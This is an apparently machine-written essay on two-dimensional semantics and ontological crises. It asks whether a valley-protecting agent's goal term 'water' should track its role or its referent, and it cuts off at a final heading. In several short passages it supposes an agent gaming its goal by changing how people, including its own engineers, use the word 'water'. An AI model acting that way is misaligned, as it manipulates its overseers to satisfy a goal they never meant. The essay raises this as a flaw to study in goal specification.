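# Two-dimensional semantics and which meaning of a goal term to keep when a world model changes

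## The two meanings of a goal term

Two-dimensional semantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of language according to which a word such as "water" has two kinds of meaning. One is a role, the description that determines what the word applies to, something like "the clear drinkable liquid in our lakes". The other is a referent, the thing or kind that the word in fact applies to, which for "water" is H2O. Everyday speakers seldom need to tell the two apart, because the clear drinkable liquid in our lakes is H2O.

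Suppose that engineers build an artificial agent and tell it to protect the water in a valley. "Water" is the agent's goal term, the word that states its goal. The agent's world model, meaning its account of what exists and how it behaves, includes lakes, rain and a clear liquid that people drink, but no chemistry. Later the agent learns chemistry and finds that the liquid consists of H2O molecules. It also finds that a factory could drain the shrinking lakes and refill them with another compound that looks and tastes the same and keeps people alive just as well. The agent can't tell from the chemistry whether this would protect the water or destroy it. The refill would be acceptable if the goal covers whatever fills water's role, but it would destroy what the agent was told to protect if the goal covers H2O. The engineers may never have thought about the difference.

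### Extension and intension

A term's extension is whatever the term applies to. The extension of "cat" is the class of cats, and the extension of a name is its bearer. Meaning must involve more than extension, as David Chalmers illustrates in *Two-Dimensional Semantics* with two words from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A "cordate" is a creature with a heart, and a "renate" is a creature with a kidney. Every creature with one of these organs has the other, so the words apply to the same animals. They still differ in meaning, since there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidney.

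Philosophers capture the difference with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. The actual world is one of them. A term's intension is the function that takes a possible world and returns the term's extension there. "Cordate" and "renate" have the same extension in the actual world but different intensions, because their extensions differ in the world with the kidneyless animal.

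For an agent with a goal, the intension matters more. The extension of "water" covers only the water that exists, but an agent that plans has to score states of affairs that do not exist yet, most of which never will. Its utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, depends on what "water" picks out in each outcome.

### Rigid designators

"Hesperus" is an old name for the bright object that appears in the west after sunset, the planet Venus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* contrasts the name with the description "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky". Both pick out Venus, but if cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, the description would have picked out Mars, while "Hesperus" would still have named Venus. The name is a rigid designator, which means it picks out the same thing in every possible world where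 that thing exists and never picks out anything else.

Saul Kripke, who coined the phrase, explains the idea in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) with the sentence "Aristotle was fond of dogs". Bertrand Russell treated names as abbreviated descriptions, so on his account the sentence might mean that the last great philosopher of antiquity was fond of dogs. If history had gone differently and somebody else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity, the truth of the sentence on Russell's reading would depend on whether that person was fond of dogs. Kripke thinks this is plainly wrong, because we are still asking about Aristotle.

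In the *Naming and Necessity* lectures, Kripke extends the point to natural kinds such as gold and water. If the mountains that in fact contain gold had contained iron pyrites instead, he would say that something other than gold lay in those mountains, not that gold had a different chemistry. Likewise, a liquid that looked and felt like water but had a different atomic structure would be "fool's water". Conversely, polywater, a substance that Soviet researchers had allegedly discovered, did not look like ordinary water, but Kripke counts it as a form of water if it is the same substance. So looking like water is neither necessary nor sufficient for being water.

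On Kripke's view, appearance still fixes the reference of the word. His clearest example is light, which people identify as whatever affects their eyes in a certain way. If everyone had been blind, there would still have been light, and if sound waves had given some creature visual impressions, sound would not have been light. The description helped people pick out the phenomenon, but it doesn't determine what counts as light in other possible worlds.

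If "water" works this way, the valley agent has an argument for refusing the refill, though it is weaker than it looks. Kripke's claim is about what an English word refers to, and the engineers could accept it and still reply that what they cared about was having something to drink.

### Necessary truths that people learn by observation

Before Kripke, philosophers tended to treat "necessary" and "a priori" as interchangeable. Kripke distinguished them. A truth is a priori if someone can know it independently of experience, and necessary if it could not have been false, which is a question about the world rather than about knowledge. He illustrates the difference with Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it could not have been false. Yet nobody has proved it, so nobody knows it a priori, and it takes a further argument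 to show that anybody could.

"Water is H2O" is the important case. Chemists had to discover it, and for all anyone knew beforehand, they could have found something else. But if "water" and "H2O" are both rigid designators and pick out the same stuff in the actual world, they pick out the same stuff in every possible world. The statement is then necessary a posteriori, meaning that it is true in every possible world but can be known only by observation. These two properties are compatible because "could" has two senses. In one sense, gold could turn out not to have atomic number 79, because the whole theory of protons might be mistaken. In the other sense, given that gold does have atomic number 79, it could not have lacked it.

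Some truths are also contingent but a priori. Cohen's lecture handout *Kripke* (2008) lists "the standard meter stick is one meter long" among Kripke's examples. Someone who uses the stick to fix the length of a metre knows that the statement is true without measuring anything, but the stick could have been longer if someone had heated it. Similarly, the engineers in the valley hardly need to investigate whether water is the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes, because that is how they identify water. But the agent could make that statement false by letting the lakes go foul.

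### A world considered as actual and as counterfactual

If "water is H2O" is true in every possible world, then "water" and "H2O" have the same intension. A single intension per term therefore can't explain why chemists had to discover that water is H2O, when "H2O is H2O" is trivial. Two-dimensional semantics explains the difference by using each possible world in two ways.

Chalmers (2004) uses Hesperus to explain how. In one possible world, the bright object in the evening sky is a satellite of the Earth, and Venus is bright only in the morning. We consider this world as actual when we suppose that our own world is like this and astronomers have been wrong all along. Hesperus is then a satellite. We consider it as counterfactual when we suppose that astronomers are right and things merely might have gone this way. Hesperus is then Venus, which does not appear in the evening in that world.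 The name picks out different things in the same world, depending on how we consider it.

Considering a world as actual also requires a point of view. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* gives an example with the chess champion Viswanathan Anand and the tennis player Serena Williams. Both could say "I am a chess player" in the same world, so a description of that world doesn't determine whom "I" refers to. Philosophers therefore use centred worlds, which are possible worlds with a marked individual and a marked time. "Water" needs a marked individual too, since its role mentions *our* lakes. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth except that the liquid in its lakes has a different chemical structure, which he abbreviated XYZ. A single universe could contain both planets, and then what "water" refers to would depend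 on who is speaking.

Chalmers uses a table to show what "water" picks out, with Earth and Twin Earth as the two candidates for the actual world. Each row corresponds to a world taken as actual, and each column to a world in which we then ask what counts as water.

| | Judged in the H2O world | Judged in the XYZ world |
|---|---|---|
| **H2O world is actual** | H2O | H2O |
| **XYZ world is actual** | XYZ | XYZ |

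Our world is the H2O world, so the top row is ours. In that row, "water" picks out H2O in every world, as Kripke holds. The row shows the secondary intension, which is the function from counterfactual worlds to what the term picks out there, given how the actual world is. The diagonal from top left to bottom right, where the actual world and the world under judgement are the same, contains H2O and then XYZ. It shows the primary intension, which is the function from ways the actual world might turn out to be to what the term would then pick out. Philosophers disagree about how to define the primary intension, and some deny that it is part of the meaning of "water".

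The table also shows why Kripke's example only seems paradoxical. "Water is H2O" is necessary because it is true in both columns of the top row. Chemists still had to discover it empirically, because on the diagonal it is true in the first cell and false in the second.

### Keeping the role and keeping the referent

An agent's goal can follow the diagonal or the row. Following the diagonal amounts to keeping the role: the agent values whatever fills the role in the outcome it is judging. Following the row amounts to keeping the referent: the agent values, in every outcome, the thing that fills the role in the actual world. Let *a* be the actual world, let *w* be an outcome, and call whatever fills a role in a given world its realizer there. Then:

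- Keeping the role: U(w) = the amount in *w* of what fills the role in *w*.
- Keeping the referent: U(a, w) = the amount in *w* of what fills the role in *a*.

The formulas differ in one letter, and when *w* is *a*, both give the amount in *a* of what fills the role in *a*. So the two policies return the same number whenever the outcome being judged is the actual world. This follows from a general principle that Chalmers states for two-dimensional semantics: at the world where someone utters a term, both intensions yield what the term actually applies to.

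Learning which world is actual therefore does not by itself make the two policies conflict. An agent that tests the lakes and finds H2O will report the same quantity of water under either policy. The two policies would also have agreed if it had found XYZ. Conflicts arise when the agent compares possible actions. Suppose the lakes hold 100 units of H2O today, and the agent is weighing a partial rescue, the refill, and neglect, which would leave all the H2O in place but poisonous.

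| Outcome | Keeping the role | Keeping the referent |
|---|---|---|
| The valley as it is today | 100 | 100 |
| Rescue: 60 units of clean H2O survive | 60 | 60 |
| Refill: 100 units of drinkable XYZ, no H2O | 100 | 0 |
| Neglect: 100 units of poisoned H2O | 0 | 100 |

Neither meaning is obviously what the engineers wanted. An agent that keeps the role will readily replace all of the original liquid with another that fills the same role. An agent that keeps the referent will let the lakes become undrinkable, because the amount of the original liquid hasn't changed.

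The two policies also differ in whether testing the lakes helps the agent. Suppose it thinks the lakes are equally likely to hold H2O or XYZ, and must choose between the rescue, which would save 60 units of whatever is there, and the refill with XYZ. If it keeps the role, the refill scores 100 either way, so a chemical test can't improve its choice. If it keeps the referent, the refill scores 0 or 100, an average of 50, so without a test it picks the rescue for a sure 60. With a test, it can choose the rescue if the lakes hold H2O and the refill if they hold XYZ, which raises its average score by 20 units to 80.

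Any outcome the agent brings about becomes actual, but this does not make *w* equal to *a*, because a centred world includes a time. Here *a* is the world as centred on the agent when its goal term acquired its reference, and *w* is a later state that some action would lead to. After a refill the lakes hold XYZ, but "water" still refers to H2O because it acquired that reference beforehand. This works only if the agent keeps that time fixed. An agent that let "water" acquire its reference afresh every morning would count the XYZ in the lakes as water the morning after the refill, and so would not have kept the original referent.

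A designer could mark the choice in the wording of the goal. Logicians studying possibility introduced an operator, "actually", that ties the evaluation of a phrase to the actual world even when the rest of the sentence is about other worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* (2010) gives the example "It is possible for everything that is actually red to be shiny", which means that in some possible world, all the things that are red in our world are shiny. The philosophers Martin Davies and Lloyd Humberstone tentatively suggested that natural kind terms might contain a hidden "actual". "Protect the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes" then expresses the role policy, and "protect the actual clear drinkable liquid in the lakes" expresses the referent policy. Few people would understand this distinction from the word "actual" alone, so a designer who relies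 on it would do better to explain it.

The agreement at the actual world depends on the assumption that the same description both defines the role and fixes the referent, but reference may work differently. On causal theories, "water" refers to the kind that has been the main cause of a community's past use of the word, whatever anyone believes about its appearance. Suppose the engineers learned the word in a region with H2O in its lakes, then send their agent to a valley that has 100 units of XYZ in its lakes and no H2O anywhere. The valley has 100 units of water by the description, but none by causal history. The policies therefore give different amounts for the actual world, even before the agent acts. Frank Jackson, who with Chalmers did most to develop the general form of two-dimensional semantics, replies that people accept causal theories because of their own judgements about cases,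 so the description can include the causal connection. That restores the agreement, but the role then has little to do with lakes or drinking.

### Ontological crises

An ontological crisis occurs when an agent's goal is no longer well defined because the agent has replaced its world model. The name comes from "ontology", which here means the set of things that a world model contains. Before chemistry, the valley agent's model might have had a quantity for the water in each lake, and its utility function added those quantities up. If the new model contains only molecules and their positions, there are no such quantities to add. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, discusses the problem using the goal of making diamonds, because diamond seems to have a crisp definition: carbon atoms with covalent bonds to four other carbon atoms. But that definition depends on atoms,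 which a new world model might not contain.

The two formulas do not resolve a crisis of this kind. The table for "water" includes both candidate worlds from the start, and the agent learns only which row it is in. In a crisis, the agent may discover that its world was not in the table, and that the words it used to describe the role, such as "liquid" and "lake", have no direct match in the new model. It then has to work out what the role amounts to in the new terms before either policy gives a number. To keep the referent, it must do this only for the actual world and then follow the realizer it finds there, whereas to keep the role, it must be able to do this for every outcome it considers.

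## Water: what the first meaning is, and who has access to it

Suppose the valley agent has not yet tested its lakes. They hold 10 units of a clear, drinkable liquid, which the agent thinks is H2O with probability 0.8 and XYZ with probability 0.2. The agent can leave the lakes alone, or drain them and refill them with either 12 units of H2O or 15 units of a third lookalike that is neither H2O nor XYZ. All three liquids are equally good to drink.

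| Option | Keeping the role | Keeping the referent, if the lakes hold H2O | Keeping the referent, if the lakes hold XYZ | Keeping the referent, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lakes alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Refill with 12 units of H2O | 12 | 12 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Refill with 15 units of the lookalike | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that keeps the role picks the lookalike, because that gives the valley the most to drink. An agent that keeps the referent narrowly prefers to leave the lakes alone. Leaving them is safe because the liquid in them counts as water whatever it turns out to be, while the H2O refill yields 12 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing.

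The agent that keeps the referent gains 1.6 units from a chemical test. After the test, it can refill the lakes with H2O if they already hold H2O, scoring 12, or leave them alone if they hold XYZ, scoring 10. Its expected score is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 11.6, compared with 10 without the test. As in the earlier example, the agent that keeps the role gains nothing from the test, because it chooses the lookalike either way.

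People usually run a test to find out what their actions would lead to. But this agent already knows that the H2O refill would leave 12 units of H2O in the lakes. It doesn't know how much it values them. If it leaves the lakes alone, it doesn't know what they will contain, but it knows that the contents will score 10. In the notation U(*a*, *w*), the agent that considers the refill is certain of the relevant part of *w* and uncertain of *a*. A designer who assigns a single number to "12 units of H2O in the lakes" can't represent this uncertainty about value. To represent it, the designer would have to include in each outcome what the lakes held in the past.

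The figures depend on the agent's confidence. If it assigns probability *p* to H2O, the H2O refill scores 12*p*, so the agent is undecided between refilling and leaving when *p* is 5/6. The test is worth most at that point, about 1.67 units, and is worth nothing if the agent is certain either way.

The agent might also be unsure which policy its engineers wanted. Suppose a unit of liquid counts equally under both policies, and the agent gives each policy a probability of one half. The expected scores are then 10 for leaving the lakes alone, 7.5 for the lookalike and 10.8 for the H2O refill. So the agent does best with the H2O refill, which it would not choose if it were certain of either policy. This holds whenever its probability for keeping the role is between about 0.17 and 0.76.

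The value of the test also depends on what the agent concludes from it. If the lakes turn out to hold XYZ, our agent concludes that water is XYZ, but another agent might conclude that the valley has no water. For that second agent, only H2O could be water, so it would choose the H2O refill from the start and gain nothing from testing. The test is worth 1.6 only to an agent that accepts, before it knows any chemistry, the conditional "if the liquid in the lakes around me is XYZ, then water is XYZ".

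The primary intension of "water" amounts to a large set of such conditionals, one for each way the world might turn out. An agent that keeps the role also needs them to work out what counts as water in each outcome. Most philosophers accept the conditional about XYZ, though surveys of ordinary speakers give more mixed results. Philosophers disagree about what makes such conditionals true and whether a speaker has any special access to them.

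### Stalnaker's diagonal

On one view, the conditionals describe how a word gets its meaning. A semantic theory states what words mean, while a metasemantic theory states which facts give them those meanings. Kripke's account of names is partly metasemantic, because it explains the reference of "Aristotle" by a chain of uses that leads back to Aristotle.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave the two-dimensional framework a metasemantic reading in 1978. As Chalmers describes it, the construction starts from one particular utterance, which could have had a different meaning. For each possible world that contains the utterance, we ask what it means there and whether that meaning is true there. The worlds where it is true make up what Stalnaker calls the diagonal proposition.

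The table covers three worlds in which someone could say "There is water in the lakes." Earth has H2O in its lakes, and Twin Earth has XYZ. On Steel Earth, which Chalmers invented, people use the word "water" for steel, and we assume its lakes contain H2O. Each row gives the meaning the utterance has in one world, and each column gives a world for which we judge whether that meaning is true.

| | Judged on Earth | Judged on Twin Earth | Judged on Steel Earth |
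|---|---|---|---|
| **Uttered on Earth ("water" means H2O)** | true | false | true |
| **Uttered on Twin Earth ("water" means XYZ)** | false | true | false |
| **Uttered on Steel Earth ("water" means steel)** | false | false | false |

The diagonal is true, true, false. If a visitor lands on one of these planets without knowing which, hears a local say the sentence, and trusts the local, the visitor can rule out Steel Earth, where the sentence would mean that there is steel in the lakes, but can't tell Earth from Twin Earth. Stalnaker designed the diagonal for situations like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his account is meant to describe what people communicate when they are partly ignorant or mistaken about the literal meaning of their own words. It doesn't require the speaker to know the diagonal in advance.

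In the 1978 paper, Stalnaker also held that a sentence whose diagonal is true in every world is an a priori truth, and that an official who says "this bar is one meter long" could not have said something false. Chalmers objects that the same sounds could have meant that some boat is two miles long. Stalnaker later allowed for worlds in which "tiger" refers to pieces of furniture, and he denied that a necessary diagonal makes a sentence a priori. On this later view, the diagonal still captures how an utterance's meaning depends on its circumstances, but not what a speaker could work out by thinking.

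### What counts as the same word

Chalmers calls readings of this type contextual because they concern what a word would pick out in a different context of use. Each reading needs a criterion for when something in another world counts as the same word, and Chalmers goes through the options.

If only the spelling has to match, "water" picks out steel on Steel Earth. On this option, every sentence, even a trivial one, is false in some world. "Bachelors are unmarried" is false in a world where those words mean that horses are cows. So we can't use this kind of primary intension to separate what people know by reasoning from what they know by observation.

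It would also be dangerous to build into an agent that keeps the role. The agent would value whatever people in each outcome use the string "water" for. It could then do very well by getting everyone to use "water" for sand, without touching the lakes.

Suppose instead that the word has to be the same word of English. Many philosophers think that a word like "water" could not have had a different referent and still been the same word. On that view, the people of Twin Earth have a different word that happens to sound like ours. The English word refers to H2O wherever the word exists, and "water is H2O" is true at every world where the intension has a value. The framework then can't explain why chemists had to discover this truth, as it was supposed to.

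A third option is to require the same descriptive content, so that someone on Twin Earth counts as using our word if they associate it with the same sort of liquid. This gives the results that two-dimensional theorists want, but it assumes that words have descriptive content, which the framework was meant to establish. Stalnaker and Ned Block had already raised this problem for such uses of the framework.

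Chalmers adds an objection that applies even if speakers share a descriptive content. The sentence "A sentence token exists" is true whenever anybody says or writes it, but people know it by experience, since reasoning alone can't show that anyone has ever spoken. "Language exists" and "I am uttering now" raise the same difficulty.

Asking what a word would refer to if somebody used it in a silent world does not clearly get around this problem. It is unclear what "water" would refer to if somebody used it in a world with no liquid and no language. And "I am uttering now" would still be true in the silent world, because we would have imagined somebody uttering it.

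Chalmers thinks the best contextual option is to hold fixed the speaker's concept rather than the word. The thought that a sentence token exists is then not always true, because a thinker in a world without language could have it and be wrong. But "I am thinking now" is still true whenever anyone thinks it, even though the thinker knows it by introspection and not a priori. There is also no agreement on whether people on Earth and Twin Earth share a concept of water. Chalmers concludes that being true whenever uttered and being a priori are different properties, and that no choice of what to hold fixed will make them coincide.

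### Supposing that a hypothesis is true

Chalmers therefore starts from hypotheses about the world rather than utterances. A claim is epistemically possible, in his sense, if a priori reasoning can't rule it out. "Water is XYZ" is epistemically possible, but "some bachelors are married" is not. A scenario is a hypothesis so detailed that someone who knew it was true could work out every other truth by reasoning.

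Let D be a full description of a scenario. The scenario verifies a sentence S if the conditional "if D, then S" is a priori. In that case, Chalmers says that D epistemically necessitates S. The primary intension of S, which he also calls its epistemic intension, is true at scenarios that verify S, false at those that verify its negation, and indeterminate at any others.

For "water is XYZ", the reasoning goes as follows:

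1. Describe a world by the appearance, behaviour, composition and location of the substances in it, and say where in that world the reasoner is. For the XYZ world, the description includes the fact that the clear drinkable liquid in the lakes around the reasoner consists of XYZ.
2. Suppose that this description is true of the actual world, and set aside everything else learned by observation.
3. Work out whether water is XYZ.

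The reasoner should conclude that it is. The reasoner only needs to be able to reach the right verdict from the description, not to define "water".

The description must not contain the word "water". When we consider the XYZ world as counterfactual, "water is H2O" is true of it, and a description that included this sentence would lead the reasoner to the wrong conclusion. So Chalmers restricts descriptions to what he calls semantically neutral terms, which behave the same way whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual. He thinks that "cause", "friend" and "philosopher" are neutral, while names and natural kind terms are not. He makes exceptions for "I" and "now", which are needed to mark the reasoner's place. The procedure assumes that a neutral description is enough to determine where "water" applies, an assumption Chalmers calls scrutability.

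The readings differ in what they say "water" picks out:

| World | Same spelling | Same English word | Epistemic reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth, with H2O in the lakes | H2O | H2O | H2O |
| Twin Earth, with XYZ in the lakes | XYZ | no value | XYZ |
| Steel Earth, with H2O in the lakes | steel | no value | H2O |
| A planet with XYZ in the lakes and no language | no value | no value | XYZ |

The epistemic reading gives XYZ on Twin Earth because, if we learned that our own world was like Twin Earth, we would conclude that water is XYZ. The word that people there use for XYZ is irrelevant, and so is the word for steel on Steel Earth. The column for the English word assumes, as above, that such a word could not have changed its referent.

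Two people can use the same word with different epistemic intensions. Chalmers's example is the astronomer Leverrier, who introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever was perturbing the orbit of Uranus. For him, it was a priori that Neptune, if it exists, perturbs the orbit of Uranus. Chalmers imagines that Leverrier's wife picked up the name without learning about Uranus. For her, "Neptune" picks out whatever her husband calls "Neptune". Likewise, the engineers may associate one role with "water" and their agent another, so any account of the word's role has to specify whose use it describes.

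Chalmers suggests the Ramsey test for philosophers who doubt that there is any a priori knowledge. The test is to accept a hypothesis for the sake of argument and see what it would then be rational to conclude. An artificial agent could do something similar by conditioning on a hypothesis and checking what its model predicts about water.

However, the results differ in some cases. If I suppose that someone has given me a drug that ruins my arithmetic, I should arguably stop trusting my belief that 57 + 46 = 103. But "57 + 46 = 103" is a priori, so its epistemic intension is still true in the world where I took the drug. Similarly, an agent that conditions on its classifier being faulty might stop trusting the classifier's verdict about the lakes, even though what counts as water hasn't changed.

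### Whether speakers grasp the function

Many critics accept that one can define a primary intension but deny that ordinary speakers know it a priori. The disagreement matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the general form of two-dimensional semantics holds that speakers always have a priori access to the truth-conditions of their own sentences.

Stalnaker holds that the metasemantic version is enough. What a word means depends on facts about its use that the speaker may not know, and we can use the diagonal to represent that dependence without attributing hidden knowledge to the speaker. In a 2001 paper he claimed that this explains Kripke's examples. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary, but there are worlds where the sentence expresses something false, and people have to rule those out by observation.

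Chalmers replies that the same is true of "all bachelors are unmarried", which nobody needs observation to confirm. To separate the two sentences, Stalnaker would have to consider only worlds where speakers use the words with the same reference-fixing intentions. Chalmers thinks the difference would then come entirely from this restriction, which brings back something close to an epistemic intension. The reply seems right about the diagonal, but it doesn't show that speakers have the knowledge Stalnaker was trying not to attribute to them.

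Scott Soames argues against the view that a name or a kind term abbreviates a description made rigid. Speaks (2009) sets out Soames's argument in *Contextual two-dimensionalism*. Suppose that "Aristotle" meant "the actual F", for some description F. Since "actual" refers to our world, anyone in another possible world who had a belief about Aristotle would also have a belief about our world. But people could surely have had beliefs about Aristotle without having any about our world.

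Kaplan's operator "dthat" avoids the problem. It turns a description into a term that just stands for whatever fits the description, so the belief is only about Aristotle. But anyone can use this method to invent a name for, say, the part of Saturn's rings closest to them, and know a priori that the thing it names is the closest part. Speaks finds it puzzling that knowledge of distant objects could be so easy to get.

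Soames also argues that two-dimensional semantics gives the wrong account of reports about what people say and believe. If such reports described primary intensions, I could report a man's remark "I am hungry" by saying "He said that I am hungry". Chalmers answers that he has never held that reports work this way. On his account, a true report of a belief has to match the belief's secondary intension but only roughly match its primary intension.

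He gives a similar answer about descriptions. His theory doesn't analyse names as rigid descriptions, and he thinks such analyses are probably wrong. Most of Soames's argument poses little problem for an agent that only has to score lakes. It would matter more if the goal were to protect whatever the engineers believe to be water, since the agent would then need a theory of belief reports.

Alex Byrne and James Pryor raise an objection about access, denying that people who use a name or a kind term have a priori knowledge that identifies its referent. People use "Gödel" successfully while knowing almost nothing about Gödel. Descriptions of how the name is used don't help much. As Speaks points out, "whatever I refer to as 'Gödel'" is circular, and "whatever the person I got the name from refers to" has counterexamples.

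Chalmers agrees that speakers lack identifying knowledge, but he thinks they don't need it. It is enough that a speaker could work out who Gödel was from a full account of how the community has used the name and what the relevant people were like. The speaker might be unable to say in advance which parts of the account would matter.

Laura Schroeter doubts that even this ability amounts to a grasp of a function. On her view, when people decide what a word refers to, they try to make the best sense of their whole practice with it, including beliefs that later evidence could overturn. Someone who is sure today that water must be drinkable may drop that requirement after learning more, and still be talking about the same thing. Their present judgments about imaginary worlds are therefore provisional and need not follow a fixed rule that they already possess.

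Chalmers can reply that an ideal reasoner's verdict takes all of this into account. This preserves the definition of the primary intension, but it means that the speaker may have very poor access to it. That may be acceptable for a theory of meaning, but an agent has to act on the verdicts it can reach.

Speaks (2009), in *Epistemic two-dimensionalism*, argues that the epistemic reading counts too many sentences as a priori. He divides what he believes about Mick Jagger into two bundles of roughly equal importance, F and G. F includes singing lead on "Sympathy for the Devil", and G includes helping to organise the concert at Altamont. Suppose that in some scenario one person fits F and another fits G. Its description can't use the name "Mick Jagger" and doesn't favour either person, so the name has no referent there and "Mick Jagger exists" is false.

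It follows that "if Mick Jagger exists, then it isn't the case that one person fits F and another fits G" is true in every scenario. On Chalmers's theory, this makes it a priori. But nobody can deduce from Mick Jagger's existence that it isn't the case that one person fits F and another fits G.

A defender can accept the result and reply that, if the bundles belonged to different people, neither person would have the better claim to the name. Speaks thinks this misses the point, because it shows at most that any neutral description that settles that Mick Jagger exists also settles that the bundles belong to the same person. It doesn't show that someone who merely knows that he exists could work this out.

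His argument requires only a rough balance between the two bundles, and an agent could easily face a similar case. If the clear drinkable liquid came only from springs and the lakes held something else, each liquid would fit only half of the role "the clear drinkable liquid in our lakes", and the agent might conclude that nothing in the valley was water.

In *Chalmers and Semantics*, Raatikainen judges the theory partly circular and dependent on strong philosophical assumptions. One is that for every hypothesis reasoning can't rule out, some possible world makes it true. Theists who think that God exists necessarily, but that this can't be known a priori, would reject this assumption.

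Chalmers can do without the assumption by constructing scenarios out of sentences. He admits that his approach largely builds in the link between meaning and reason by definition. He compares it to ordinary intensions, which philosophers find useful even though their link to possibility also holds by definition. Keeping the role requires the converse of the disputed assumption rather than the assumption itself. The converse is that the agent can treat every possible outcome as a hypothesis about its own world, and far fewer philosophers object to that.

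### What the agent can consult

On the epistemic reading, the agent can consult a role. Before it tests the lakes, it can suppose that they contain XYZ, work out that water would then be XYZ, and plan the test accordingly. The calculation at the beginning of this section assumed an agent like this.

The agent needs to state its hypotheses without using the goal term. If "water" is a basic quantity in its world model, with one number for each lake, the agent has no description of the lakes from which it could infer that they contain water. Every hypothesis already includes the amount of water in each lake, so the conditionals become trivial, such as "if the lake contains 10 units of water, then the lake contains 10 units of water." Chalmers discusses this worry about his own theory and replies that a vocabulary much smaller than that of English is enough to describe a scenario. That may be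 true of people, but somebody has to build the vocabulary into an agent.

The idealisation also causes a problem because Chalmers constructs scenarios in an imaginary language with infinitely long sentences and a term for every possible concept, while an actual agent can only form hypotheses that its world model can express. If the agent later adopts a model with new concepts, it will face hypotheses it could not have considered earlier. The epistemic intension of "water" might determine what the word refers to under each of them, but the agent could not have worked this out in advance.

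On the metasemantic reading, the role is a fact about how the symbol got its meaning, and the agent has no better access to it than an outside investigator does. Suppose the agent knows from a chemical test that the lakes hold 10 units of XYZ, but thinks it equally likely that its engineers taught it "water" with samples from these lakes or with texts from a region where the lakes hold H2O. If it keeps the referent, leaving the lakes alone scores 10 in the first case and 0 in the second, an average of 5. Refilling them with 12 units of H2O scores 0 and 12, an average of 6. If it could read its training records first, it would choose correctly in either case and average 11. The records would therefore raise its average score by 5, and another chemical test would not raise it.

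The two readings differ less when a speaker uses a word deferentially. For somebody who uses "water" to mean whatever the people around them call "water", Chalmers accepts that Steel Earth verifies "water is steel". An agent might well use its goal terms this way, and its designers may consider this safe, since they know better than the agent what they meant by those terms.

If a deferential agent keeps the role, however, it values in each outcome whatever the engineers call "water" in that outcome. It can raise its score by changing how the engineers talk, which is the flaw that made the spelling version dangerous. If it keeps the referent, it values whatever the engineers called "water" when the term acquired its reference, so changing their vocabulary later does not affect its score.

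### Symbols that get their content in other ways

This section has so far assumed that the engineers can identify what the agent's word means. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever question this in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*. They argue that an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses, and that its symbols could get their contents from facts that play no part in giving human words their meaning. They describe their discussion as exploratory.

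Their main argument is that metasemantic facts are contingent. Kripke's case for the causal account of names starts from the fact that people count a name as referring to the person at the origin of the chain of uses, even if the descriptions they associate with it fit somebody else. Tyler Burge's case that meaning depends on a speaker's community starts from people's willingness to let experts correct them. In a community that ignored causal origins and refused correction, words would get their meanings differently. So although the English word "water" refers to H2O by way of samples and experts, a machine's symbol "water" may not work the same way.

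Several theories of human meaning would need changing to apply to AI systems. The philosopher Paul Grice explained an utterance's meaning in terms of the speaker's intentions, and a system may have none. Donald Davidson explained it in terms of what best makes sense of the speaker's perceptions and actions, and a system may lack both. Cappelen and Dever had in mind systems such as GPT-3, a text-predicting language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Davidson's account is a better fit for an agent that takes readings from lakes and opens sluices.

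Cappelen and Dever also use GPT-3 as an example of how an alien metasemantics might work. The model learned from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Its sentence "snow is white" may mean what the same sentence means in English, because the conventions of English cover both. But the meaning may instead depend on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text, in some way that people can't fully understand. Cappelen and Dever don't claim that it does, only that output that looks like English could still work this way, and that the model's words might express contents different from ours.

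They also set limits on what could count as metasemantics. Suppose Alex says his pet rock is telling us that it is snowing, and that it does so because of how its quartz crystals are arranged. This isn't convincing, since the arrangement doesn't explain why the rock should be right if it is snowing and wrong if it isn't.

They suggest asking what contents are for when a system's contents are so strange that even truth and falsity don't apply. On one account, a causal chain determines what "Aristotle" refers to because names help people pool information about distant things they track imperfectly. If some unfamiliar facts about an AI system gave its symbols a comparable use, there would be good reason to count those facts as its metasemantics.

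An odd origin does not show that a symbol has an odd meaning. Cappelen and Dever point out that familiar contents could come from alien mechanisms and alien contents from familiar ones. The valley agent might have acquired "water" through a process unlike any human childhood and still mean H2O by it. But if the agent has no content that matches ours, neither policy helps the engineers, because neither the role nor the referent would be one they wanted to preserve.

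Cappelen and Dever make the same point about Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. An AI without the concepts of injury and harm can't be given that instruction. They suggest looking for the nearest concept it does have, and checking whether facts about human flourishing determine what that concept applies to. For "water", the engineers could check whether the symbol's content depends on what is in the lakes and what people can drink.

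Cappelen and Dever also distinguish two kinds of deference, using a made-up word, "gloobish". Suppose an AI system has found a category that people have no word for, and its red light flashes when it detects an instance. People could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the system picks out when its red light flashes". They call this semantic deference, because the deference is part of what the word means. With metasemantic deference, "gloobish" means the feature itself, and people's reliance on the system explains how the word came to mean it.

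In the valley, the agent would instead defer to its engineers. Semantic deference gives the agent a goal about whatever the engineers call "water". An agent that keeps the role could satisfy that goal by changing their vocabulary. With metasemantic deference, the agent's word would mean what theirs does. If they mean H2O, its goal is about H2O, and it gains nothing by persuading them to use the word differently.

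Metasemantic deference is also harder to bring about. Designers can stipulate semantic deference, but nobody knows exactly what it takes for one speaker's word to inherit its meaning from another's. In people, deferring may involve respecting others and thinking that they know more. Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can defer in this way to an AI system, which may not merit respect and may know nothing. Engineers are more suitable for an agent to defer to, but it's unclear whether the agent can have these attitudes toward them.

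## Questionnaires on lookalike substances: which meaning people keep

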